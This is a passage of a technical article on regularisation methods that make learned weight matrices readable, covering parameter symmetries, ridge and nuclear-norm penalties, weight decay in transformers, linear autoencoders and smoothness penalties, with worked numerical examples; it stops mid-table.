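# Regularisation methods for making learned linear transformations interpretable

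## Why a trained weight matrix is hard to read

A neural network turns an input, such as a recorded signal or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a weight matrix W, a rectangular table of numbers, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Training starts with random matrices and adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Even after training, the numbers in a matrix usually look almost random to a person reading them.

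Regularisation methods are one response to this difficulty. A regularisation penalty is a term added to the training or fitting objective to favour some solutions over others. Statisticians and engineers mostly use such penalties to make unstable problems solvable or to improve predictions on new data. Here the purpose is to produce a matrix, or a description of one, that a person can understand.

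### Layers, preactivations and singular vectors

In a fully connected network every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021), in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, write such a network as

y = F_n W_n ⋯ F_2 W_2 F_1 W_1 x

The formula runs from right to left. W_1 multiplies the input x, the nonlinear function F_1 acts on the result, W_2 multiplies that, and so on up to the output y. The outputs of W_k are the layer's preactivations, and the outputs of F_k are its activations. In most networks F_k treats each number separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, while tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Each position in a layer's list of numbers is a unit, or neuron. Row i of a weight matrix holds the weights unit i uses to sum its inputs, and column j holds the effect of input j on every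 unit.

Any matrix W can also be described by its singular value decomposition (SVD), W = U S V^T. The columns of V are orthogonal input directions, the columns of U are orthogonal output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds the gains. Multiplying x by W measures how much of x lies along each input direction v_k, multiplies that amount by the gain s_k, and outputs the result along the direction u_k. The sum of these contributions is Wx. An engineer who thinks in terms of filters can find this far easier to read than a grid of entries, provided that the directions mean something.

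A penalised fit minimises L(W) + λR(W), where L measures the misfit to the data, R is the penalty, and λ sets how much misfit the designer will accept for a lower R. The ridge penalty is the sum of squared weights. A sparsity penalty may count the nonzero weights. A smoothness penalty may add up the squared differences between neighbouring weights, so it depends on a definition of which weights are neighbours.

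### Hidden units come in no order

Weights that connect to a network's inputs or outputs can often be interpreted directly. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) points out that the first layer of an image network connects to the red, green and blue channels of the picture, so its weights make sense as small images. Between two hidden layers, a researcher can look up every weight just as easily but doesn't know what the values it connects represent.

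Amey and colleagues make this precise with DEERNet, a small network for a method in structural biology that measures distances between magnetic tags on a molecule. DEERNet receives a signal sampled at 256 successive times and returns a probability for each of 256 successive distances. The simplest version has two weight matrices, and about 80 hidden units are enough to link them. Neighbouring columns of the first matrix correspond to neighbouring times, and neighbouring rows of the second correspond to neighbouring distances. The hidden units have no such order, because training starts from random weights and does not reward placing related units side by side.

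Amey and colleagues call hard-to-read trained weight matrices "scrambled". They hold that one linear transformation from the left and another from the right would give a matrix deep inside the network ordered inputs and outputs. The first matrix, W_1, needs only the left transformation and the last matrix only the right one, because the data fix the order of the network's inputs and outputs. The researchers state as an assumption that readable coordinates exist.

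An earlier version of the article (Amey, Keeley and colleagues, 2019) describes a network whose first weight matrix differs measurably between its input and output sides. The network removes noise from voice recordings, and its input is a block of 129 frequencies at 8 time points, stretched into a list of 1,032 numbers. The matrix shows no visible structure, but when the team compared each row with shifted copies of itself and averaged over all rows, they found a faint pattern that repeats every 129 elements. The pattern runs along the input side, where the order comes from the data.

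### Different matrices, same function

Shuffled units are the mildest form of the problem. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function, or the training objective, unchanged, and some symmetries change a matrix completely. If two layers have no nonlinear function between them, then for every invertible matrix G, the pair (G W1, W2 G^-1) computes the same function as (W1, W2), because W2 G^-1 G W1 x = W2 W1 x.

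The table gives three versions of a network that turns two numbers into their sum and their difference.

| Version | Rows of W1 | Rows of W2 | Hidden values for x = (5, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| B | (3, 1) and (2, 0) | (1, −1) and (−1, 2) | (17, 10) | (7, 3) |
| C | (10, −10) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0) | (30, 7) | (7, 3) |

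Version A is easy to read. Version B is derived from A using the matrix G with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and it is hard to tell from its first matrix that the network computes a sum and a difference. The SVD does not solve this problem, because the gains of W1 also differ between the versions: they are 1.41 and 1.41 in version A but 3.70 and 0.54 in version B.

If G is a rotation R, then R W = (R U) S V^T, so only the output directions turn, while the gains and input directions stay the same. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is still enough to leave the SVD of each layer in a linear network underdetermined. Amey and colleagues warn that the singular vectors of a scrambled matrix are scrambled too. A rotation of the hidden units, however, scrambles only the singular vectors on the hidden side and leaves those that face an ordered input or output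 unchanged.

In a purely linear network, one could avoid this difficulty by reading the product W2 W1, which is the same for every G. Voss and colleagues do something similar in real image networks by multiplying adjacent matrices and ignoring the nonlinear functions or replacing them with linear ones. The results are often informative but sometimes wrong. For example, certain units that detect boundaries respond equally to a change from coarse to fine texture and from fine to coarse. These two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so the boundary units appear to have no connection to the texture detectors that drive them.

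The nonlinear function also helps by removing most of the symmetries. With ReLU between the two matrices in the table and an input of (2, 5), version A has preactivations (7, −3), which ReLU turns into (7, 0), and this is also the output. Version B has preactivations (11, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and its output is (7, −3). So A and B now compute different functions. Version C still gives the same output as A on every input, because it only swaps the two units and multiplies one of them by 10.

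*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the reason. If σ treats all entries alike, shuffling them before or after applying σ gives the same result: Pσ(x) = σ(Px) for every permutation matrix P. With ReLU, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. With tanh, one can flip the sign of both, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects these and other cases.

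A nonlinear network has less freedom than a linear one to change its weights without changing its function, but it still has a lot. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! relabellings for a layer of d units. For a layer of 80 tanh units, relabellings and sign flips together give about 10^143 different pairs of matrices that compute the same function. These changes don't make the matrices harder to read, because they only reorder rows or multiply them by a constant, and a row that had a meaning keeps it.

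The list of symmetries may or may not be complete, depending on the nonlinear function. According to Zhao and colleagues, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x if a = 0 and b = 0, and also if a = 0 and b = −1, but no rescaling turns one pair of values into the other.

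Networks with more units than they need have even more freedom. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer in which a unit can have duplicates, or several units can cancel one another's effect on the output. Two such networks can compute exactly the same function even when the similarities between hidden activations for different inputs in one network are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. A rotation would preserve these similarities, so the networks differ by more than a choice of coordinates.

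Transformers, the networks behind current language models, bring back some of the linear case's freedom to change the matrices without changing the function. Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. No elementwise nonlinear function acts on the stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how, with a common normalisation step called RMSNorm, one can rotate all the matrices that read from or write to the stream together without changing the function at all. Inside an attention head, the component that moves information between words, Zhao and colleagues find that one can insert any invertible G and its inverse between the query and key matrices without changing the function.

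*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes a privileged basis, where something in the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with single units, from a non-privileged one, where it makes little sense to ask what a single unit means. It classes the residual stream as non-privileged, and adds that even a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will line up with units. In practice, however, a privileged basis does emerge in residual streams, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports the usual explanation, which is that the training algorithm Adam adjusts each coordinate separately and so does not treat all rotations alike.

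### What "interpretable matrix" can mean

Researchers who call a matrix interpretable can mean at least five different things, and a matrix can be interpretable in one of these senses but not the others.

In the most literal sense, a weight matrix is interpretable if a person can point to one weight and explain what it does. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests this for individual weights across the whole training distribution, in networks whose weights are mostly zero. Penalties on the weights themselves, whether for sparsity or for smoothness, aim for this kind of interpretability. But knowing what a weight connects is not enough to explain what it does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct connections between units with recognisable meanings. The strongest direct connection from the word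 fragment "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next fragment, a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Anyone who read this connection literally would credit the network with a rule that only makes its predictions worse.

A matrix with unreadable entries can still have readable singular vectors. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each pair of singular vectors in the fully connected layers of GPT-2, an early family of language models, as a detector for a pattern in the input and an effect on the output. The method needs no retraining, but its success depends on how far training has fixed the coordinates. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) observe in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that, in a linear network, a ridge penalty on each layer narrows the possible changes of coordinates between layers from all invertible G to rotations.

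Amey and colleagues care more about making the layer's output signal intelligible than about making the matrix's entries or singular vectors intelligible. A matrix can produce smooth, recognisable signals without being smooth itself. A penalty on the layer's outputs serves this aim, while a penalty on the weights may fail to achieve it or may constrain the matrix more than necessary.

Someone tracing how a network produces one behaviour may care most about having few connections to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers with sparse weights, then prunes them to small circuits, which are sets of units and connections that suffice for one task. Sparsity can conflict with smoothness. For example, a permutation matrix has only one nonzero entry in each row but is very jagged, while a matrix whose rows are slow sine waves is smooth but has almost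 no zeros.

The remaining meaning is stability, or getting the same result from every training run. A pattern that appears only with some random starting weights is a poor guide to how networks solve the task. Amey and colleagues trained 100 copies of DEERNet from different starting points and reached the same interpretation each time, apart from details such as overall signs and circular shifts. Those networks were small, and the comparison came after the change of coordinates. For language models, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesises that transformers with the same architecture but different random seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, single coordinates should match between models no better than random directions do.

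de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how well they match. The team ran 627 sentences through language models from six families, paired each unit of one model with the most strongly correlated unit of another, and checked the pairs on sentences that had played no part in the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation the team could find did much better than the native units, so the coordinates are neither arbitrary nor shared. de Varda and colleagues also insist that an axis which recurs from model to model need not have any content a person can name. A penalty that singles out one solution can secure the recurrence and do nothing for the content.

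### Penalties during training and after it

Adding a penalty during training changes the network that is learned. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an essay on an online forum, describes regularisation as a way to steer training towards preferred models, and raises the question of whether it could favour interpretable ones. Its example is the tree regularisation of Wu and colleagues, which penalises a network according to the size of the decision tree needed to imitate it. The resulting networks kept their accuracy but took nearly twice as long to train, and the tree the reader gets only approximates the network.

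In the linear case, versions A, B and C in the table above fit any data equally well, so the misfit L is the same for all three. The sum of squared weights is 6 for A, 21 for B and about 203 for C, so with even a small λ, training will favour A. The network computes the sum and the difference in every version, so these are not artefacts of the penalty, although the preference for A may be called one.

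Theiss and colleagues extend this to a more general argument for such penalties. They select the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights from all those that symmetries connect. Under conditions they specify for ReLU-type functions, the selected networks contain no units that cancel one another, and each remaining feature is weighted in the hidden activations in proportion to its contribution to the function. The similarities between hidden activations, which could otherwise vary almost without limit, are then uniquely determined. The theorem concerns exact minima in networks with one hidden layer, but ordinary training of a deep network with a modest penalty need not end at such a minimum.

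Larger values of λ make the weight matrix easier to read but reduce the network's accuracy, and the network computes a different function than it would have otherwise. This matters when the goal is to understand an existing network. The weight-sparse transformers are new models, so using them to study an ordinary dense model requires coupling the two with learned bridges at each layer. The researchers describe the results of this step as preliminary.

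A penalty applied after training changes only the description of the network. Someone who finds version B in a trained linear network can search for the G that makes G W1 as sparse as possible and still go on using version B. This also works with a nonlinear function between the layers, as long as the description keeps G^-1 just before that function. Descrambling (Amey et al.) does this with rotations that make a layer's preactivations smooth. Because G^-1 G cancels, the new description is exactly as accurate as the old one for any G, so its accuracy is no evidence that the chosen coordinates are the right ones. A search for the smoothest or sparsest coordinates will also return an answer for any matrix, including a random one.

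## Tikhonov regularisation and what a ridge penalty makes readable

The ridge penalty is the simplest case of a method for solving unstable equations that carries the name of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. For a single linear layer, the method looks for the weight matrix W that minimises

‖WX − Y‖² + λ‖ΓW‖²

Each column of X is one input example, the same column of Y is its target output, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix Γ determines which properties of W are penalised. If Γ is the identity, every squared weight counts equally, which gives the ridge penalty. If Γ takes differences between neighbouring rows, so that ΓW is a kind of derivative, smooth matrices have the smallest penalty. Penalising ΓW compares weights that lead to different outputs, while penalising WΓ^T compares weights that come from different inputs.

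### Unstable problems and filter factors

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes little when the data change little. Fitting a matrix can easily fail this test. If there are fewer examples than inputs, infinitely many matrices fit the data equally well. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, the data barely indicate how to divide the weight between them, and a little noise can produce a huge positive weight on one and a huge negative weight on the other. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this instability of ordinary least squares and gives ridge regression as the remedy. *Predictive Performance Test based on the Exhaustive Nested Cross-Validation for High-dimensional data* (2024) traces the method to Tikhonov's work of 1943 and that of the statisticians Hoerl and Kennard from 1962 to 1970.

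When Γ is the identity, the solution takes two lines. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

2(WX − Y)X^T + 2λW = 0, and so W = YX^T (XX^T + λI)^-1

The matrix XX^T has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λI makes every eigenvalue at least λ. The inverse therefore always exists, and there is exactly one solution, however few or correlated the data are.

The singular value decomposition of the data, X = P S Q^T, makes the effect of λ visible. The columns of P are directions in the space of inputs, and the singular value s_i measures how much the examples vary along direction p_i. Substituting this into the solution gives

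W = Y Q diag(s_i / (s_i² + λ)) P^T

Without the penalty, the middle factor, s_i/(s_i² + λ), would be 1/s_i. Dividing the first by the second gives the filter factor, s_i²/(s_i² + λ), which is the share of the least-squares answer that remains along p_i. For λ = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Singular value of the data | Multiplier without penalty | Multiplier with ridge | Filter factor |
|---|---|---|---|
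| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |

Ridge keeps almost all of the unpenalised fit along the direction in which the data vary most, and removes 99% of it along the direction in which they vary least, where the unpenalised fit would have multiplied any noise by 10. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) adds up the shares removed, 1 − s²/(s² + λ), to measure how far the fitted values depart from the training targets. In the table these shares add up to 1.5, so the fit keeps the equivalent of 1.5 of the three directions.

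These directions come from the data. They are generally not the singular vectors of W, because the columns of YQ need not be orthogonal.

### Single weights under a ridge penalty

For example, W might map the readings of two thermometers hanging side by side to a single output. The thermometers' common movement has a singular value of 10, and the difference between them has a singular value of 0.1. The true output is the average of the readings, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but noise adds 1 to the part of the output that varies with the difference. Least squares then returns weights of 7.57 and −6.57, which a reader would take for strong opposing effects. Ridge with λ = 1 returns 0.565 and 0.425.

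Here the penalty has removed a false pattern, which makes the weights more readable. But suppose the true output depends only on the first thermometer, with weights 1 and 0. With the same noise, ridge returns 0.570 and 0.420. This fit is nearly identical to the previous one even though the true rules are quite different, because the rules can barely be distinguished from the data and the penalty pulls the weights towards an even split.

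If two inputs are exact duplicates, ridge gives them equal weights, because the output depends only on the sum of the weights and the equal pair has the smallest sum of squares for any given sum. Splitting a total weight c equally between the two copies reduces the penalty from λc² to λc²/2, so the pair behaves like one input with half the penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) derives the equal split from the SVD and notes that ridge also pulls the coefficients of correlated inputs towards each other, whereas the lasso, which penalises absolute values, tends to keep fewer inputs.

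A small ridge weight can therefore mean that an input hardly matters, or that it shares its effect with other, nearly identical inputs. Sometimes an even spread of weights is accurate. *Predictive Performance Test* gives the example of genome-wide association studies, where researchers choose ridge because they expect many small effects rather than a few large ones. The fit itself cannot confirm that expectation.

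There is a more general reason why ridge does little for single entries. For any rotation R,

‖RW‖² = tr(W^T R^T R W) = tr(W^T W) = ‖W‖²

The squared entries of the rows (5, 0) and (3, 4) both sum to 25, although the first row involves one input and the second involves two. So the penalty is the same for a matrix with readable entries and a rotated copy of it. If the entries turn out to be readable, the data, the nonlinear function or the training algorithm fixed the coordinates.

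Rotating the hidden layer of version A of the earlier sum-and-difference network by 45 degrees gives a network whose first matrix only multiplies the two inputs by 1.41 and −1.41, while the second matrix does all the adding and subtracting. The squared weights still add up to 6. A ridge penalty therefore favours version A over version B but is the same for version A and its rotated form, so it doesn't determine whether the hidden units represent the inputs or their sum and difference.

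### Penalising both factors of a product

When two matrices multiply each other directly, a ridge penalty on each has an effect that a ridge penalty on a single matrix lacks. Let the network compute with W = AB^T, and let the penalty be half the sum of the squared entries of A and B. Many pairs (A, B) give the same W, and training can choose the cheapest. The lowest possible cost is the nuclear norm of W, written ‖W‖_*, which is the sum of its singular values:

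min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = ‖W‖_*, over all A and B with AB^T = W

The proof uses the singular value decomposition W = U S V^T. The sum of the singular values is tr(U^T A B^T V), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, and so at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). Equality holds when A = U√S and B = V√S. In the sum-and-difference network both singular values of the product are 1.41, so the squared weights of the two layers must add up to at least 2 × 2.83 = 5.66. Multiplying Version A's first matrix by 0.84 and dividing its second by 0.84 brings it to this minimum.

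The change from squares to a plain sum matters for weak directions. A squared penalty on a singular value s has slope 2s, which fades to nothing as s approaches zero, so weak directions shrink without ever disappearing. The nuclear norm has slope 1 all the way down. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out both cases for a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. With a single penalised matrix, every singular value s of the target map becomes s/(1 + λ), and the rank stays the same. With two penalised factors, s becomes s − λ, or zero if s is below λ. For λ = 0.4 the formulas give:

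| Target singular value | One penalised matrix | Two penalised factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |

Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the effect holds beyond this simple setting and before training ends. For any differentiable loss, every local minimum with penalised factors corresponds to a local minimum of the nuclear-norm problem, subject to the rank that the factors allow. When training takes very small gradient steps, the loss changes A^T A and B^T B by the same amount, so only the penalty affects their difference, which decays exponentially. Once the two are equal, the squared penalty and the nuclear norm coincide.

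A lower rank leaves fewer pairs of singular vectors to inspect, but it does not make the remaining pairs meaningful. Because the nuclear norm is unchanged by rotation, penalising it does not directly make the entries of the product easier to interpret.

### Weight decay and rank in transformers

Attention heads contain such products. The query and key matrices enter the attention scores only through W_K^T W_Q, and the value and projection matrices also act as a product. Most transformers train with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. This is equivalent to a ridge penalty under plain gradient descent, but Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay* that the equivalence does not hold for training algorithms that rescale each coordinate separately. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, is one of these. Kobayashi and colleagues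 show that it settles at the same points as a ridge penalty of a different strength, but only under simplifying assumptions, so the case for real transformers rests on experiments.

Their experiments support the theory. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention matrices clearly lowered the rank of both products, and even the usual strength of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they did not train, half the sum of squared norms nearly equalled the nuclear norm in every head. Lower rank did not always improve prediction. At the strongest decay they tried on the other layers, perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 11.63 with no decay on attention, 11.52 with 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25.

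Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the measurement on larger models and found a smaller reduction in rank. In OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the default decay of 0.1 left the attention products close to full rank. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but hardly affected the value–projection product. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–projection product stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with the model's performance. At the settings most developers use, then, the identity may apply without much reducing the number of directions a reader has to interpret.

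Outside attention, stronger weight decay can raise the rank instead of lowering it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. In one small fully connected network, the effective rank of the first matrix at the end of training was 71 out of 128 with a decay of 0.01, 99 with 0.03 and 116 with 0.1. From 0.3 upwards, the weights shrank almost to nothing, the effective rank fell to 1, and accuracy was at chance. The nuclear norm identity applies to matrices that multiply each other directly, and gives no guarantee for a matrix followed by a nonlinear function. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern, in which moderate decay lowers the rank while preserving the top singular values, and too much collapses the whole matrix. It also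 suggests that low rank may not be enough for language models, because they have to memorise rare words.

Penalising the nuclear norm of each matrix encourages low rank directly. Andriianov and colleagues do this by subtracting a constant from the singular values at each step, whereas ordinary weight decay multiplies them all by the same factor. In a language model with 257 million parameters, a moderate setting cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. Their aim was compression, and they could shrink a model with 500 million parameters by a factor of 1.89 for a 4% rise in loss, compared with a factor of 1.14 after ordinary weight decay. They did not examine whether the remaining directions are interpretable.

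Han and colleagues studied activations rather than weights. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal activations to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. The classifiers were generally more accurate at every layer when the model had been trained with stronger weight decay, so the information was easier to extract linearly. This helps researchers who already know what to look for and have labelled examples, but the matrices that produced the activations may be no easier to interpret.

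### Principal directions in a linear autoencoder

Kunin and colleagues analyse the linear autoencoder, which is the clearest case of a ridge penalty making something readable. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. In the linear version, an encoder W1 maps m inputs to k hidden units and a decoder W2 maps them back, so the network minimises ‖X − W2 W1 X‖². The error is smallest when the network keeps the k principal directions of the data, the orthogonal directions along which the examples vary most.

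Without a penalty, the network learns the space that these directions span but not the directions themselves, because an invertible G between the layers can still change the decoder's singular vectors. The product W2 W1 doesn't identify the directions either. It is a projection that leaves every vector in that space unchanged, so all its nonzero singular values equal 1 and don't distinguish one direction in the space from another.

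Kunin and colleagues took up the problem because of an unexpected result. An earlier paper had reported, with a theorem, that the principal directions could be read off a trained linear autoencoder. Its experiments worked, although the symmetry under G implied that they should not. Kunin and colleagues checked the code and found that it used a ridge penalty, as is common practice. The earlier paper's author later retracted the theorem.

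The case of one input, one hidden unit and one output shows what the penalty does. With x² = 4 and λ = 1, the loss with separate penalties is

4(1 − w2 w1)² + w1² + w2²

For a given product, the last two terms are smallest when w1 and w2 are equal. Writing p for the product, the loss is then 4(1 − p)² + 2p, which is smallest at p = 0.75. There are exactly two solutions, with both weights at 0.87 or both at −0.87. Penalising only the product gives a loss of 4(1 − p)² + p², which is smallest at p = 0.8. Every pair of weights with that product is then equally good, including 0.8 and 1, or 8 and 0.1. The separate penalties also make both weights zero once λ exceeds x², whereas a penalty on the product shrinks it but never makes it zero.

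The same happens in higher dimensions, where rotations and reflections are the only G that leave the separate penalties unchanged for every pair of matrices. At every point where the gradient vanishes, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, W1 = W2^T. Minimising the loss then gives

W2 = U (I − λΣ^-2)^(1/2) O^T

The columns of U are the principal directions, Σ² holds their eigenvalues of XX^T, and O is an arbitrary rotation or reflection of the hidden units. This formula is an SVD of the decoder, so the output-side singular vectors are the principal directions for any O. The network drops any direction with an eigenvalue below λ.

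The team checked this on 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with nine hidden units. The left singular vectors of the decoder, displayed as images, matched the principal directions up to sign only when the encoder and decoder had separate penalties. On synthetic data, penalising only the product made its singular vectors match the principal directions but did not bring the encoder and the transposed decoder together. Interpreting one layer at a time therefore requires separate penalties.

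Ridge makes the singular vectors readable here and leaves the entries arbitrary. The principal directions come from the data, and standard software would find them without a network. The penalty makes them visible by giving each direction a different gain. In the synthetic experiment, the singular values of the data ran from 1 to 20, with λ = 10 and ten hidden units. By the formula, the gains of W2 W1 run from 0.92 to 0.975 instead of all being 1, and only this small spread separates one direction from the next. Directions with equal eigenvalues would remain mixed, and a direction of large variance need not correspond to anything a person would name.

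### Unequal penalties and slow convergence

Removing the remaining rotation would make each hidden unit readable without an SVD. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) does this by giving each hidden unit its own penalty coefficient, λ_1 < λ_2 < … < λ_k, so that rotating the hidden units changes the total penalty. Suppose two units have coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2, and the two directions they must carry have squared lengths of 0.9 and 0.5 in each layer. Assigning the longer direction to the unit with the smaller coefficient gives a total penalty of 2(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.38. The opposite assignment gives 0.46, and an even mixture gives 0.42.

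Bao and colleagues prove that, if the largest penalty is below the smallest of the top k eigenvalues of the data covariance, the solutions with the lowest regularised loss assign one principal direction to each hidden unit, in order of variance. The sign of each unit's weights remains arbitrary. Every local minimum is also a global one, so gradient descent cannot get permanently stuck in a wrong arrangement.

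It can take very long to reach the right one, however. The differences in cost between rotations are small compared with the cost of reconstructing the data badly. Training first moves quickly to the right space and then creeps along a narrow, curved valley towards the right rotation. The time this takes depends on the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature at the solution. Bao and colleagues derive a lower bound for it that holds even with the best possible choice of penalties:

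2(k − 1)(σ_1² − σ_k²) Σ(σ_i² − σ_k²) / (σ_1² σ_k²), with the sum running from i = 2 to k − 1

If the eigenvalues σ_i² are k, k − 1, and so on down to 1, the bound is 583 for ten hidden units and 6,173 for twenty. In practice the best penalties are also unknown, since they depend on the eigenvalues the network is supposed to find.

On MNIST with 20 hidden units, the unequal penalties aligned the units with the principal directions slowly under gradient descent with momentum and faster under Adam. But on synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, neither method reached even a loose standard of alignment within 50,000 passes through the data once the hidden layer was large. The reconstruction error barely shows this problem, because it is already low when the slow phase begins. Stopping training then would leave a network that performs well but whose hidden units are still mixtures of the principal directions.

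Bao and colleagues propose an update rule that adds a small rotation of the hidden units to each gradient step. The rotation leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, and in their tests it aligned the units much faster. It is not the gradient of any loss, so no penalty could reproduce it. A simpler alternative in this linear case is to train with equal penalties and compute the SVD of the decoder afterwards.

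### A ridge fit in place of transformer blocks

Ridge can also fit a linear map to a network that someone else has already trained. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, use it to shorten language models by removing a run of consecutive transformer blocks and putting a single matrix T in their place. They pass a small set of texts through the original model and record M, the output of the last fully connected part before the cut, Y, the rest of the signal at that point, and L, the output of the last block to be removed. With one row per word fragment, they minimise

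‖MT + Y − L‖² + α‖T‖²

This is the ridge problem from the start of the section, transposed and with α in place of λ. Its solution is T = (M^T M + αI)^-1 M^T (L − Y). This matrix merges with the weights just before the cut, so the shortened model has no additional parameters.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with a quarter of its blocks removed. Accuracy is an average over several question-answering and reasoning tests, relative to the original model. Perplexity is measured on Lambada, a collection of passages for testing word prediction.

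| What replaces the blocks | Relative accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing removed | 100% | 3.1 |
| Nothing | 82.5% | 2,217 |
| Linear map, α = 0 | 89.6% | 21.2 |
| Linear map, α = 1,000 | 89.5% | 20.8 |
| Linear map, α = 10,000 | 89.8% | 22.9 |
| Diagonal map | 88.4% | 89.1 |
| Orthonormal map | 85.7% | 700.6 |

The linear map recovers a good part of what the removed blocks did, although its perplexity of 21 is still far from 3. Fitting the direction of the output instead of minimising squared error did better, with 90.9% accuracy and a perplexity of 15.9. Raising the ridge penalty from α = 0 to α = 1,000 made little difference, as accuracy stayed the same and perplexity improved by 0.4.

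None of this is evidence that T is readable. It has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, almost 17 million numbers, and Shopkhoev and colleagues evaluate the shortened model without interpreting the matrix's entries or singular vectors. If anything, the small effect of α is a reason for caution about interpreting the entries. The filter factors show that a ridge penalty changes T most along the directions in which the recorded activations vary least. Differences in T along those directions affect the model's behaviour least, so maps with different entries can perform equally well.

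The team tried diagonal and orthonormal maps "to improve the interpretability" of the method. A diagonal T would be easier to read, since it consists of 4,096 gains, one for each coordinate. Relative accuracy falls only from 89.6% to 88.4%, but perplexity rises from 21 to 89. A reader could also see from the gains how much the map amplifies each coordinate, but not what the coordinate stands for.

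## Smoothness penalties on the weights

A smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring weights in a row, so unlike a ridge penalty, it depends on their order. It has the Tikhonov form ‖DW‖², with a difference matrix D in place of Γ.

For first differences, the rows of D look like (−1, 1, 0, 0), so multiplying a column w of W by D gives the steps w2 − w1, w3 − w2 and so on. For second differences, the rows look like (1, −2, 1, 0), and the product gives the changes in slope. The penalty is zero in both cases when the weights are equal, and under second differences it is also zero when the weights rise in a straight line.

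On a grid, D has one row for each pair of neighbours. *Incorporating Prior Information with Fused Sparse Group Lasso* (Beer, Aizenstein and colleagues, 2018) gives D for a cube of 2 × 2 × 2 points, which has 8 weights and 12 neighbouring pairs. D can be built the same way for any graph. The penalty is then the sum of (w_i − w_j)² over all connected pairs, which equals w^T D^T D w, where D^T D is the graph Laplacian.

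Total variation uses the absolute differences between neighbouring weights instead of the squared differences, so for a row of weights it is the sum of |w_{i+1} − w_i|. In three dimensions, the usual version squares the differences along the three axes at each point, adds them and takes the square root, then sums the results over all points. Researchers often add a lasso penalty to push unneeded weights to zero. Adding it to squared differences gives GraphNet, and adding it to total variation gives a form of the fused lasso.

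### One weight vector under three penalties

Suppose the true weights are (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5), and noise turns them into y = (1, −1, 0, 6, 4, 5). The table shows the w that minimises ‖w − y‖² + λR(w) for each penalty R. Regression reduces to this problem when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The penalties have different scales, so the values of λ are not comparable between them.

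| Penalty R | λ | Fitted weights | Step in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1, −1, 0, 6, 4, 5 | 6 |
| Ridge | 1 | 0.5, −0.5, 0, 3, 2, 2.5 | 3 |
| Squared first differences | 1 | 0.68, 0.36, 1.40, 3.85, 4.14, 4.57 | 2.44 |
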